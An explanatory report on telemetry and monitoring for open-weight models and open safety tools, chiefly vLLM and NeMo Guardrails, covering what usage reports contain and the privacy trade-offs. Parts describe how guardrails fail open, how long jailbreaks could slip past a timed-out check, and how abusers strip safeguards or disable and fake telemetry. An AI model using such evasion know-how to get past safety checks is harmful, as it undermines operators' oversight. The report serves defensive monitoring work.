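# Monitoring how open safety tools and open models are used in practice

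## What telemetry is and why open releases are hard to observe

Telemetry is data about a program's use and performance that the program sends to its developers. Makers of browsers and operating systems have long collected it to find crashes and learn which features people use. Developers who publish AI models, or tools for keeping AI models safe, want the same kind of information but have more trouble getting it, because once other people have downloaded the files, the developer usually cannot see where they run, how often they fail or who abuses them.

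If a developer publishes a filter for keeping customers' email addresses out of a chatbot's answers, and an update breaks it at one company, the developer finds out only if somebody there notices and writes in. Model developers have little more information. In *Analytics for model downloads*, an undated thread on the forum of the model registry Hugging Face, James reported a million downloads and "no way of answering" when people asked how others were using the model. A Hugging Face employee had already explained that, for privacy reasons, the company did not log which user downloads which model.

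### Basic terms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download and run its parameters, the numbers that training produces. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). People often call such models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

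To run the downloaded weights, a user needs an inference engine, the software that loads them and uses them to answer requests. A familiar example is Ollama, which runs models on a person's own computer.

A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library screens incoming messages for suspect web addresses and for hate or violence, and screens the model's answers for email addresses. The library is an open safety tool, which means openly published software or models used to test, filter or supervise AI systems. Some of these tools are themselves language models. For example, *gpt-oss-safeguard* checks a text against a policy the user has written and labels it as a violation or safe.

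TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models, provides an everyday example of telemetry. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, TRL sends one anonymous ping each time somebody starts a training tool, with details such as the library version and the type of tool. Engineers often use the word "telemetry" more broadly. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide to a widely used standard for instrumenting software, uses the word for any data that a system emits about its behaviour, wherever the data goes. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of privacy, because where the data goes determines who can see it.

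Tracing means keeping detailed records of individual requests. For instance, a trace can follow a request to load a web page through a gateway, a back-end service and a database. Whoever runs the software keeps these records, and the developer does not receive them. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library offers both telemetry and tracing, and NVIDIA warns users on its *Telemetry* page not to confuse the two. Telemetry goes to NVIDIA, while traces, if the user switches tracing on, go to a system the user chooses. A company can therefore learn a great deal from good traces about how a guardrail behaves without the guardrail's developer learning any of it.

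The NVIDIA telemetry is opt-out, since the library sends it unless the user turns it off beforehand. An opt-in program sends nothing until the user agrees. The usual example is a newly installed program that asks for permission to send crash reports and sends nothing before the user clicks yes.

### Three places from which use is visible

Most of the events a developer would want to observe happen on the user's own machine, where the developer has the least control. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally run models as "less monitorable or not monitorable". The user controls what runs on the machine and what data leaves it, and the same is largely true of a rented cloud server, where the tenant chooses the software. If the code is open, the user can delete the telemetry entirely rather than just turn it off. Model developers face an additional problem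 because weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data. Any telemetry about a model's use has to come from the inference engine or the tools around it, and it goes to the makers of that software.

A company that hosts the model can observe much more of its use. Users send each request to the host's servers, where the host can monitor requests, limit their rate and block accounts. The host may not be the developer. When Solaiman and colleagues compared four leading models in early 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was available through an API only from third parties, so they, not Meta, could observe that traffic. How much use passes through hosts probably depends on the model's size. The same comparison put the cost of the processors for running Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, which pushes many users towards a host. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer,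 where neither the developer nor a host could observe its use.

The third vantage point consists of public traces: download counts, copies and modified versions of a model, and published code that mentions a tool. Registries, code platforms and the people who choose to publish on them control these traces. A download count requires no telemetry because the registry counts requests for files on its own servers, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains. The registry also decides how much detail to share. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers large customers a paid export of individual requests that includes the country and a scrambled version of the user's identity or network address. This is much more detail than James could get.

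*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends looking to the companies that distribute open models, because the developers may be badly placed to track their models' impact. Distributors can count downloads or queries and could publish periodic reports on adoption. These reports would give a better picture of how far models spread, but the totals would not show whether the models' answers were any good or what people did with them.

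A single tool may run in more than one of these places. OpenAI's guardrails library runs on the user's machine and can guard a model that Ollama runs on the same machine. But its moderation check, according to OpenAI, relies on the company's hosted moderation service, so the text of the messages leaves the machine when that check is on. A user who knows only that the tool is open and the model is local could easily miss this.

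### Failure and misuse

A developer who wants to know what goes wrong is asking about both failures and misuse. Failures are accidental, as when a safety check crashes, blocks a harmless message, or fails open, meaning that it lets a message through unchecked because the check broke or timed out. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone strips the safeguards from a model to produce illegal images. Surveys of AI risk make a similar distinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, separates misuse from accidents and counts the developer's loss of visibility into how a model is used after release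 among the misuse risks.

Failing open is the easiest of these events to overlook. If one of OpenAI's guardrails cannot run, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist, the library by default reports that the check found nothing, and the conversation continues. OpenAI calls this the fail-safe mode and offers a stricter setting that raises an error instead. The default keeps a chatbot running when a minor component breaks, which many operators will want, but an operator who does not look for errors could go without the check for weeks. A counter that stores only the total number of checks that failed to run would expose the problem without recording anyone's messages.

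Wrongly blocked messages are harder to detect because the software cannot distinguish a wrong block from a right one. A jump in blocks could come from an attack, a new group of customers or a badly tuned filter. Somebody has to read at least some of the messages to find out, and at that point the data becomes sensitive.

Abusers also have less reason to report than legitimate users do. A company whose guardrail keeps crashing will want to tell the developer so that it gets fixed, while an abuser has every reason to stay silent. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable the safety filters that come with it. Switching off telemetry is no harder. Careless abusers will leave the defaults on, so telemetry would still pick up some abuse. But the reports will mostly come from people with nothing to hide, so a lack of reported abuse is very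 weak evidence that abuse is rare.

Even users who are willing to report failures won't report all of them, because some are hard to notice. Tse and colleagues note that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Nothing crashes when this happens, so the user may not know that anything has changed. When a developer does find and fix a fault, the fix reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it.

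### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' complaints about monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and 157 from a larger NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table gives NIST's question for each category and applies it to an open guardrail.

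| Category | NIST's question | What it could mean for an open guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After an update, the filter misses more email addresses |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | The check times out when traffic is heavy |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Customers keep rewording harmless questions to get past a block |
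| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Someone finds a wording that defeats the filter |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | The operator's logs hold personal data for longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | One flaw blocks speakers of a dialect across many products |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature excerpts, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That seems plausible, but the counts depend on who attended and which papers the reviewers picked, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem is.

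Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring "may infringe security and privacy" as a barrier that cuts across all six categories. Participants wanted to know how to review system logs without invading users' privacy, and how to monitor anything in a secure environment with no outside connection. The literature also warns that even when an AI agent's identifier reveals nothing about its user, the times and details of the agent's activity may allow a third party to work out who the user is. Similarly, a telemetry report that contains no name can still identify a company if its combination of settings is unusual enough. Coarser data lowers this risk but also hides the unusual cases the developer was looking for, which one of the reviewed papers calls a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Participants also wanted to know who uses a system, because a fault is more serious when the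 users are children or doctors, but telemetry designed to protect privacy leaves out this kind of information.

Rao and colleagues also name the underuse of telemetry as a gap, but the only support they quote is a remark that people should think harder about what telemetry reveals about usage patterns. They offer better support for their point about the alternative, automated requests for feedback such as pop-up surveys. Participants expected most people to ignore these requests and unhappy users to be the ones who answer. This leads to non-response bias, because the developer hears only from people who differ from those who don't respond.

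Rao and colleagues discuss open-weight models briefly, under large-scale impacts. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to the literature, reviewing downstream use also takes continuing resources, and there may be no central body to do it. Rao and colleagues do not propose a remedy. Their study covers AI systems and the components around them, but not the spread of models through the economy, so it largely excludes the public traces that developers of open models most often rely on.

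### Four questions for each case

Developers have tried many ways around these obstacles, and the same four questions help in judging any of them.

The telemetry a developer collects can be a count of failed checks or a copy of the messages that failed, and these expose very different information. What telemetry exposes also depends heavily on whether a report carries a persistent identifier, a number that stays the same over time and lets the developer link all the reports from one installation.

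The engineer who installs a guardrail can consent to its telemetry or refuse it, but the customers whose messages pass through the guardrail will often not know that it exists.

Usage data may go to the maker of an inference engine, a hosting company or a registry, and never reach the model's developer.

The failures and misuse that telemetry can reveal depend on what it records. A download total shows reach but not faults. A host's logs could show both faults and misuse, if the host is allowed to read what users write.

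## vLLM: what software that runs open models reports

vLLM is an open-source inference engine built for servers. A company that wants to run an open-weight model for its staff or customers can install vLLM on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), load the model's weights into it and send it requests in the format of OpenAI's API. Its best-known technique is PagedAttention. A model that is writing an answer has to keep intermediate results for all the text so far, which takes up a lot of GPU memory. PagedAttention stores these results in small blocks rather than setting aside one long stretch of memory for each conversation, so one GPU can serve more people at once.

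Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls vLLM the most widely used open-source engine for running language models and reports more than 5.6 million installations a month through Python's package installer. The number of users is probably much smaller, since automated systems install the package repeatedly. The vLLM project is still better placed than most model developers to see how people run open models, because vLLM runs models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and many others.

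### The default report

According to its documentation, vLLM sends anonymous usage data by default so that its engineers know which hardware and settings to work on first. The documentation includes a sample report from early 2024 with 26 fields, which the table groups by subject.

| Fields | Values in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | A string of 32 random-looking digits and letters | Links reports from the same run |
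| Cloud provider | GCP | The machine is rented from Google |
| Processor and memory | 24 Intel Xeon processors, 101,261,135,872 bytes | Size of the machine apart from its GPUs |
| Operating system | Linux, with the exact build | Systems the engine has to support |
| GPUs | Two NVIDIA L4s with about 23.6 GB each | Hardware worth optimising for |
| Model architecture | OPTForCausalLM | The design of the model, here Meta's OPT |
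| Version and entry point | 0.3.2, LLM_CLASS | The user called vLLM from Python code, not as a web server |
| Time and source | 28 March 2024, "production" | When the report was written, and a label for its origin |
| Number format | 16-bit numbers, no quantization | How much the user has compressed the model |
| Splitting | 1 | The user has not split the model across GPUs |
| Memory settings | Blocks of 16, 90% of GPU memory | How the engine stores its intermediate results |
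| Optional features | Four on/off settings, all but one off | Features people use |

The report contains no prompts, answers, user names or model names. It does give the model's architecture, such as OPTForCausalLM, which is the name of code that can run any model of the same design. vLLM would therefore report the same architecture for an original model and for a copy retrained to write malware.

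vLLM's current public source code also reports the GPU software version and the values of selected environment variables, which are settings that a user passes to a program from outside. It still has no field for the model's name.

vLLM generates a new random identifier each time it starts, so a server that runs for six months without restarting keeps the same one throughout. While running, vLLM sends a short report every ten minutes with the identifier and the time. These reports show how long a run lasts and, combined with the GPU count from the first report, give the number of GPU hours. For example, an eight-GPU server that runs for a day sends about 144 short reports and accounts for 192 GPU hours.

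Other fields could still link two runs on the same machine. Each report includes the exact memory size in bytes, the processor type, the operating-system build and the number of GPUs. Thousands of identical rented machines will share the same values, but an unusual server in a company's own data centre may be the only one with its combination. The receiving server also gets each report's network address, as with any web request. Hugging Face tells users of TRL, its training library, about this, but vLLM's documentation does not mention it.

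### The local copy and the off switches

vLLM adds each report to a file on the user's machine, `usage_stats.json`, and then sends the same data to the project's server. Users can therefore check what leaves the machine without having to trust a privacy policy. The documentation presents the file as a way to preview the data, but the code writes and sends in one go. By the time a new user opens the file, the first report has usually gone.

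A person running vLLM can stop the reports by setting any one of three environment variables (VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS, VLLM_DO_NOT_TRACK or DO_NOT_TRACK) or by creating a file called `do_not_track` in vLLM's configuration folder. Either is easy for someone who knows about the telemetry. People who send messages to the server can't turn it off, but the reports don't include their messages.

Companies that redistribute vLLM can decide for their customers whether it sends usage reports. In Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the sample command for starting the company's version of vLLM turns the reports off, so customers who copy the command will never send one. Red Hat employs several of vLLM's project leads, so an outsider's distrust of the project doesn't explain the setting. Large companies, which are Red Hat's typical customers, are probably under-represented in the data as a result.

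### What the project has published

The project once promised that the data "will be publicly released", according to older documentation preserved in nm-vllm, a modified edition of the engine. In the current documentation, it promises to release only a subset, after cleaning and aggregation, and the example it links to is still the 2024 usage report.

vLLM (2025) reported in its *2024 Retrospective and 2025 Vision* that GPU hours had grown about tenfold in six months and that more than 20% of deployments used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The project also published charts of use by model architecture and of GPU hours by hardware maker. Model developers could use the charts to estimate roughly how popular their architectures were, but the individual reports went to vLLM.

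Later figures are harder to trace to the telemetry. *State of the Model Serving Communities* (inferenceops, 2026) reports that the project shared a retrospective on 2025 as a video and slides. A 2026 conference slide from vLLM gives a figure of more than 500,000 GPUs running the engine around the clock, but cites no source. An estimate like this could be based on the ten-minute reports or on conversations with a few very large users.

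The telemetry covers only users who leave it on and whose servers can reach the internet. If a report fails to send, vLLM keeps running without notifying the user. The tenfold growth is so large that changes in who reports are unlikely to explain most of it. The 20% figure is less reliable, because companies that quantize their models may be more or less likely than others to turn telemetry off.

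### How TensorRT LLM and TRL compare

NVIDIA has its own inference engine, TensorRT LLM. In February 2026 one of its developers, arysef, in *[RFC]: User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, proposed telemetry "fairly similar" to vLLM's and asked users whether they would leave it on, switch it off but not mind it, or object to it even with an off switch. The proposal ruled out collecting prompts, model outputs and persistent identifiers, and included automated checks to prevent anyone from widening the collection by accident.

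NVIDIA's team went ahead with telemetry in TensorRT LLM, and it is on by default, according to the README. As with vLLM, users can turn the reports off by setting DO_NOT_TRACK, and TensorRT LLM adds a command-line option that does the same. The table compares TensorRT LLM with vLLM and TRL.

| | vLLM | TensorRT LLM | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | At the start, then every ten minutes | At the start, then every ten minutes, up to 1,000 times | One each time a training tool starts |
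| Identifier | New for each run | New for each run | None listed |
| Model | Architecture | Architecture | Architecture if Hugging Face's software knows it, otherwise "other" |
| Scale | Exact number of GPUs | Exact number of GPUs | Number of parallel processes, as 1, 2–8, 9–64 or 65+ |
| Cloud provider | Yes | No | No |

The limit of 1,000 short reports lets NVIDIA follow a run for about a week. TensorRT LLM's list of fields also omits the machine's total memory, which makes it harder to recognise a particular server. But the list does not mention the proposal's safeguard of reporting the architecture only "if it's a known one". If a company has given a secret design a revealing name, that name could end up in a report.

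TRL avoids this problem by reporting unknown architectures and users' own training tools as "other". The ranges protect large users in a similar way, since a laboratory training on 3,000 GPUs appears in the same group as one training on 70. Hugging Face loses very little by this, because it wants to know which tools to maintain and which hardware to test, and neither decision depends on the exact size of the largest run. The lack of an identifier is a bigger problem, because Hugging Face cannot tell from the reports alone whether a thousand starts came from a thousand users or from one user with an automated script. It reduces this distortion by sending no reports from automated test systems that identify themselves.

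### How much the reports reveal about failures

None of these three tools sends error messages. If vLLM crashes, the reports it sends every ten minutes stop, but they also stop when someone shuts the server down on purpose.

Version 0.20.0 of vLLM, released in May 2026, contained two serious faults. One broke OpenAI's gpt-oss on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs when users split the model across several of them, and the other made DeepSeek V4 much slower on another type of NVIDIA hardware. The project published two emergency patches within days. Luu attributes the faults to a lack of full tests for those combinations of model and hardware, and does not mention the usage reports. The team has since built a system that tests 17 such combinations every night for speed and accuracy of answers.

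The telemetry might have helped with the gpt-oss fault. If many runs with the same version, architecture and GPU type had ended within minutes, an engineer watching the data might have suspected a problem. The telemetry would not have shown the slowdown, because the servers kept running and the standard report has no field for speed. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the ten-minute reports could carry performance measurements, and a measure of speed would reveal far less about users than their messages would. But users would still have to run the faulty version before anyone could notice the problem, whereas tests can catch it before release.

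Hugging Face has collected more about failures from another of its tools, the inference engine Text Generation Inference. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* explains that the engine reports when it starts and stops, and can also send the type of an error and a stack trace, which lists the steps the program was carrying out when it failed. It sends these reports only when it runs inside a Docker container, a common way of packaging server software. Users can switch off all reporting or only the error details, which is sensible because someone who worries about what a stack trace might reveal can still be counted.

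### The Linux Foundation's policy

vLLM's default looks stricter or looser depending on what one compares it with. It is normal among inference engines, but the non-profit that hosts the project has a more demanding rule on paper. The University of California, Berkeley contributed vLLM to the Linux Foundation in July 2024, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *vLLM*. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the project and oversees its governance.

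Under the Linux Foundation's *Telemetry Data Collection and Usage Policy* (2019), projects should not collect telemetry by default. To collect it, a project must first get permission from the foundation's legal team, which examines the exact data, how the project will store and use it, and whether the reporting mechanism creates security holes. The data must be fully anonymous and contain nothing confidential. The lawyers also review how the project notifies users and requires their consent before collection begins. If they approve, the project must document the telemetry publicly and make the data available to all project participants.

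The policy raises the problem that an employee may click "yes" on a simple consent button without having the authority to share the employer's data. It does not cover download totals, or data that companies collect for themselves through their own versions of the software. The foundation introduced it in October 2019, just after the software company GitLab dropped a telemetry plan because users protested, as Packt reported at the time.

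The foundation lists completed reviews of Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software to cloud servers, and KubeVela, which does a similar job, but none of vLLM. Spinnaker's case suggests that the foundation applies the consent requirement loosely. Tomsu (2020), in *Spinnaker*, announced that the project had approval and would turn its telemetry on by default in the next version. Spinnaker's *Usage Statistics* confirms that the telemetry is on unless an administrator disables it. KubeVela's *User Improvement Plan* likewise tells people who do not want to take part to turn off a setting. Spinnaker does follow the rule on sharing, by publishing charts and giving access to the raw data on request.

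The policy covers any Linux Foundation project, which appears to include vLLM. It is less clear whether the foundation's lawyers have ever reviewed vLLM's telemetry. Neither vLLM's page on usage data nor its *Governance Process* mentions a review. vLLM's absence from the list is not conclusive, because the Linux Foundation's *Telemetry Data and Open Source* refers to a separate policy, with its own review forms, for projects organised under a related company, LF Projects, LLC. vLLM was already collecting data in March 2024, months before it joined the foundation, and the policy has no special rule for projects that already collect telemetry when they join.

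If the lawyers did apply the policy as written, vLLM would have trouble meeting two of the policy's terms. It sends its first report without asking for consent, and the project promises the public a subset of the data rather than giving all participants access. The approval of Spinnaker suggests that the missing consent might not prevent vLLM from being approved.

### Whether such reports could detect misuse

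An inference engine handles every message, but its telemetry could catch people who use open models for scams or illegal images only if the reports contained the messages or some other revealing sign. The abuser would also have to leave reporting on and run the code unmodified.

A scam operation and a translation service can run the same model on the same GPUs with the same settings, and vLLM's current reports would not distinguish them. The project could collect more revealing data, such as a fingerprint of the model's weights, and compare it with the fingerprints of models that have had their safeguards removed. But any further training changes the fingerprint, and many people use models without safeguards for legitimate research or to write fiction that ordinary models refuse to write.

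Users can turn off vLLM's reports with one line, and blocking the connection works just as well. Removing the reporting code is not much harder, because vLLM's maintainers "design for easy forking and customization". An abuser could also send false reports, since the code attaches no proof that a report comes from a real installation. Because the code is public, honest users can check what it collects, but abusers can also see what to remove.

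Careless abusers would still leave the reports on, since someone who follows an online guide to setting up a scam chatbot may never learn that vLLM sends them. To find these people, the project would have to collect revealing data from everybody else. If, for illustration, 100,000 servers sent reports, 50 of them belonged to careless abusers, and an automated filter classified 99% of servers correctly, the filter would flag about 50 abusers and about 1,000 innocent users. Somebody would then have to tell them apart by reading private messages, which could include questions to a hospital's chatbot or drafts from a law firm. Collecting from a random sample of servers would expose fewer people but miss most of the abusers.

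The project could do little about the abusers it did find. They have no vLLM account to close, and the identifier in their reports changes when they restart the engine. To act against them, the project would have to identify them by collecting network addresses or persistent identifiers from everyone, as well as the messages. In Europe and Britain, this would probably also raise problems under consent law. Many companies would switch reporting off in response, and vLLM would lose the hardware data that it can collect today with much less intrusion on privacy.

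## NeMo Guardrails: what an open safety tool reports

A guardrail can detect misuse more easily than an inference engine can, because it already sorts harmful messages from harmless ones. Attackers also have less control over its telemetry. A scammer who runs vLLM can turn off vLLM's telemetry, but a customer who tries to trick a bank's chatbot can't change the settings on the bank's server. NVIDIA could therefore learn a lot about attacks and broken checks from the telemetry in NeMo Guardrails, its open-source guardrail library, but it limited that telemetry to how people configure the library.

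### How the library works

A company installs NeMo Guardrails between its users and a language model and lists the checks it wants, which NVIDIA calls rails, in a configuration file. The main kinds are input rails, which check users' messages, and output rails, which check the model's answers. Companies can also write their own rules in Colang, a small language NVIDIA designed for this purpose. Model developers can build safety in during training, but the 2023 paper *NeMo Guardrails* points out that rails work while the model is running, so the people who deploy it can define their own rails.

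One of the built-in checks looks for jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Some jailbreaks contain machine-generated gibberish. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains that the check uses an older language model, GPT-2 Large, to measure how predictable the beginning and end of a message are, and treats very unpredictable text as an attack. This rule caught 49 of 50 gibberish attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless messages. But NVIDIA set the threshold using the same 50 attacks, so the score is a poor guide to how well the rule would catch new ones. A second rule, which compares a message's length with its predictability, caught 31% of a broader set of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless messages. NVIDIA would learn much more about both rules from real traffic than from test sets like these.

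### One startup report

NVIDIA added usage reports, its first source of usage data, in version 0.22.0, which GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* dates to 22 May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the same version added logging, tracing and metrics to IORails, the newer of the library's two engines. These give operators better tools for finding failures.

The library sends a report whenever a program creates the object that runs the checks. The table groups the 19 fields in NVIDIA's sample.

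| Subject | Values in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Session number | A random string | Links the reports from one run |
| Software | Version 0.22.0, Python 3.13.7, Linux with the exact build, Colang 1.0 | Systems NVIDIA has to support |
| Model provider | nim | NVIDIA's own software for serving models |
| Checks | Four, on input and output | How much the company screens |
| Active safety features | Content safety, jailbreak detection, topic safety | Which built-in checks are on |
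| Custom rules | 0 | How many Colang rules the company has written |
| Way of running | Library, with the LLMRails engine | The checks run inside the company's own program |
| Other settings | Tracing, knowledge base and streaming all off | Optional features people use |
| Time, type and source | 9 April 2026, startup, guardrails | When and why the library sent the report |

The sample has three safety features but four checks, which would fit a company that applies content safety to both messages and answers. The library reports only the number of custom rules, so a rule name that mentions a secret product, for example, stays private.

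NVIDIA's list of built-in features has 24 entries, including products from other companies such as CrowdStrike, Trend Micro and Guardrails AI. NVIDIA can therefore see how often its users choose these products, which is commercially useful. It may publish charts of the most popular features but does not promise to.

As with vLLM, the library generates a new session number after each restart. The number appears in the local copies of the reports and in those sent to NVIDIA, but the library does not use it again. This makes it hard to follow a company over time or to count companies. A server that splits its work among eight processes can show up as eight sessions. Programs that create a new guardrails object for every conversation send a startup report each time, all with the same session number. These reports reveal roughly how many conversations the program handles, which NVIDIA probably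 did not intend.

### The heartbeat, the local file and the off switches

According to NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.telemetry*, a background thread in the library sends a heartbeat every ten minutes. Each heartbeat is a copy of the first startup report with a new time and the label "heartbeat". The thread doesn't look at the checks again, so if every check stopped working, the heartbeats would still list them as active for as long as the program ran.

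Before sending a report, the library tries to write a copy to `usage_stats.json` on the user's machine, much as vLLM does. When the file reaches 10 MB, the library keeps it as a backup and starts a new one. At roughly 600 bytes per report, 10 MB holds about four months of heartbeats from a single process. The copy leaves out the wrapper added to each sent report, so it lacks the processor type. If the library can't write the file, it sends the report anyway.

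An operator can stop the reports much as with vLLM, through an environment variable such as NEMO_GUARDRAILS_NO_USAGE_STATS or a `do_not_track` file. The operator has to do this before the library starts, since a later change does not stop heartbeats that are already running. Opting out also stops the library from writing the local copy, so a cautious company that wants to preview its report could instead start the library once on a machine with no internet connection. The library would write the file, try once to send the report, and give up within five seconds.

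The library also sends nothing during automated tests that it can detect through standard settings. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* shows 479,164 downloads in 30 days, but that figure includes installations by automated systems, so NVIDIA's reports should give a better picture of real use. However, they miss versions before 0.22.0, which do not have the reporting and still made up about a fifth of downloads over the latest quarter.

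### What NVIDIA can and cannot see

NVIDIA excludes the following from the reports:

- prompts, answers and any other user messages
- model names, locations and parameters
- passwords, access keys and web addresses
- the text of rules and configuration files
- token counts, response times and all other measures of individual requests
- file paths, usernames and network addresses

The library leaves the sender's network address out of each report, but NVIDIA's server, like vLLM's, still receives that address when the report arrives.

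These choices leave NVIDIA with adoption data (versions, settings and active features) but no failure data, which would show whether the features worked. NVIDIA can tell that a session has jailbreak detection switched on, but not whether the check ever blocked a message, crashed or failed open.

Two faults fixed in version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails would not have shown up in the reports that installations send to NVIDIA. The content-safety check asks a language model whether a message is harmful and then interprets the reply. Before 0.24.0, IORails could treat a reply it failed to interpret as a successful check, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version. The library's server also silently returned a passing result when the requested type of check could not run on the messages it received.

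Adoption data becomes useful once somebody has found a fault of this kind. NVIDIA could count the sessions that run IORails with content safety on a version older than 0.24.0. The number may be large, because version 0.23.0 alone accounted for 27.5% of downloads over the latest quarter, compared with 43% for 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 together. If many sessions were still exposed, NVIDIA could publish a more prominent warning or repair the older version as well. It could not contact the affected companies, because the reports don't identify them.

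NVIDIA collects more data about results from some of its other tools. Safe Synthesizer, for example, produces artificial records to stand in for private ones. According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy*, it reports whether a run finished, how long it took, and overall scores for quality and privacy. The broader NeMo Platform reports whether commands succeeded, and keeps the same random identifier for 30 days. So NVIDIA already has a system that can transmit failure data. It may have been more careful with Guardrails because the library handles messages from people who never chose to use it, whereas an engineer starts a Safe Synthesizer run deliberately.

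### A hypothetical example: a check that times out

A hypothetical bank's chatbot receives 50,000 messages a day, and NeMo Guardrails checks each one for jailbreaks. The bank runs the check on a separate server, as NVIDIA recommends, but without a GPU. In NVIDIA's tests, this setup took an average of 2.06 seconds per message, compared with 0.12 seconds on a GPU, and longer messages took more time.

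Suppose an update to the library gives each check two seconds and lets the message through if time runs out. Then 30% of the bank's checks time out, and 15,000 messages a day reach the model unchecked. These are mostly the longest messages, and many jailbreaks are long because they describe an elaborate role for the model to play. An engineer who tries a one-line jailbreak after the update will see the check block it and conclude that the check still works. Customers may be happier, since the check now blocks fewer harmless messages by mistake.

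The table compares what NVIDIA would learn from its present reports, from one additional counter and from full message logs.

| Data sent to NVIDIA | What NVIDIA would learn | What the data would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Present report | Somebody runs the new version with jailbreak detection on | The installation's settings |
| Present report plus a weekly count of timeouts | The check timed out 105,000 times in a week | A weakness, and a rough idea of the bank's traffic |
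| Full message logs | Which attacks got through and how the model answered | 350,000 customer messages a week |

The counter would reveal the fault, but one bank's total would not explain it, because the bank's server might be overloaded. If timeouts had jumped across hundreds of sessions on the new version and stayed rare on the old one, the update would be the most likely cause. NVIDIA would not need a persistent identifier for this comparison, because it only has to group the reports by version. The developers of the Go programming language have found bugs with crash counters that work in a similar way.

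A total alone is also hard to interpret, because 105,000 timeouts would be alarming for this bank but trivial for a service with a billion messages. NVIDIA could also collect the number of checks, but many companies regard their traffic as a trade secret. A safer option would be for the library to calculate the percentage of checks that timed out and report only its range: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, or above 10%. The bank would fall in the top range, and NVIDIA would not learn how many customers the bank has.

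A counter's main weakness is that it records only the failures its developers anticipated. A count of timeouts would have missed the content-safety fault, because the software treated those checks as successful. NVIDIA could count several kinds of error, including replies that the library fails to interpret, but a check that runs normally and gives the wrong answer would still go uncounted.

Crash reports cover more kinds of error and carry more risk. Sonar's *Telemetry and privacy* describes a command-line tool that sends the type and message of an unexpected error and the steps that led to it. Sonar removes the path of the user's home folder before sending a report, and users can turn off crash reports while leaving usage reports on. A guardrail would need stricter rules, since an error message about an unreadable text might quote the text. The type of error and the name of the check would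 usually be enough to start an investigation.

Unlike counters, full logs would let NVIDIA's engineers read the long messages that slipped through, work out which were attacks, and measure how often the check would have caught them. They could also find harmless messages that the check had wrongly blocked. But NVIDIA, a company the customers had never dealt with, would then have a copy of every conversation between the bank and its customers, including account problems and family circumstances. Few banks would accept this, and a timeout would not come close to justifying it.

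Some commercial products do collect this kind of data. TrendAI states in *Default Collection* that its AI Scanner sends the company its scan results, including the model's full responses, and that customers who object should uninstall it. But a scanner normally works with test prompts, so its logs are less sensitive than a bank's conversations.

NVIDIA could also learn something about misuse by counting blocked messages. If blocks doubled in one week across hundreds of unrelated companies, a new jailbreak might be spreading, though the count alone would not prove it. The count also would not cover people who run an open model for criminal purposes, since they have no reason to install a guardrail.

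### Whether failure counts could help attackers

NVIDIA's server would hold each session's failure count, and it receives the network address each report came from. Anyone who stole both would have a list of companies whose jailbreak checks were failing. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by discarding the addresses on arrival and keeping only totals for each version. Adding random noise to each count before sending it would give further protection but make small counts less accurate.

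Published totals would be much less dangerous. If NVIDIA announced that one in ten sessions on a certain version had frequent timeouts, attackers would learn that long messages were worth trying, but not which companies to target. They already get similar hints from release notes, which describe faults that companies on older versions still have. NVIDIA could also withhold the figures until a fix was available, as software makers commonly do with security flaws.

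Many companies would worry more about how their own customers would react. The bank may have told customers that it screens every message, and a record of 105,000 timeouts a week would contradict that. The local copy of the report would also keep this record on the bank's own machine, where a regulator or a court could ask for it. For customers, this is a reason to count timeouts. But the reports are voluntary, and companies that expect bad numbers have the strongest reason to turn them off. If they did, the totals would make the guardrail look more reliable than it is.

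This would matter less for finding faults than for measuring how common they are, because NVIDIA needs only a few dozen honest reports to notice that something broke in a new version.

### What other safety tools report

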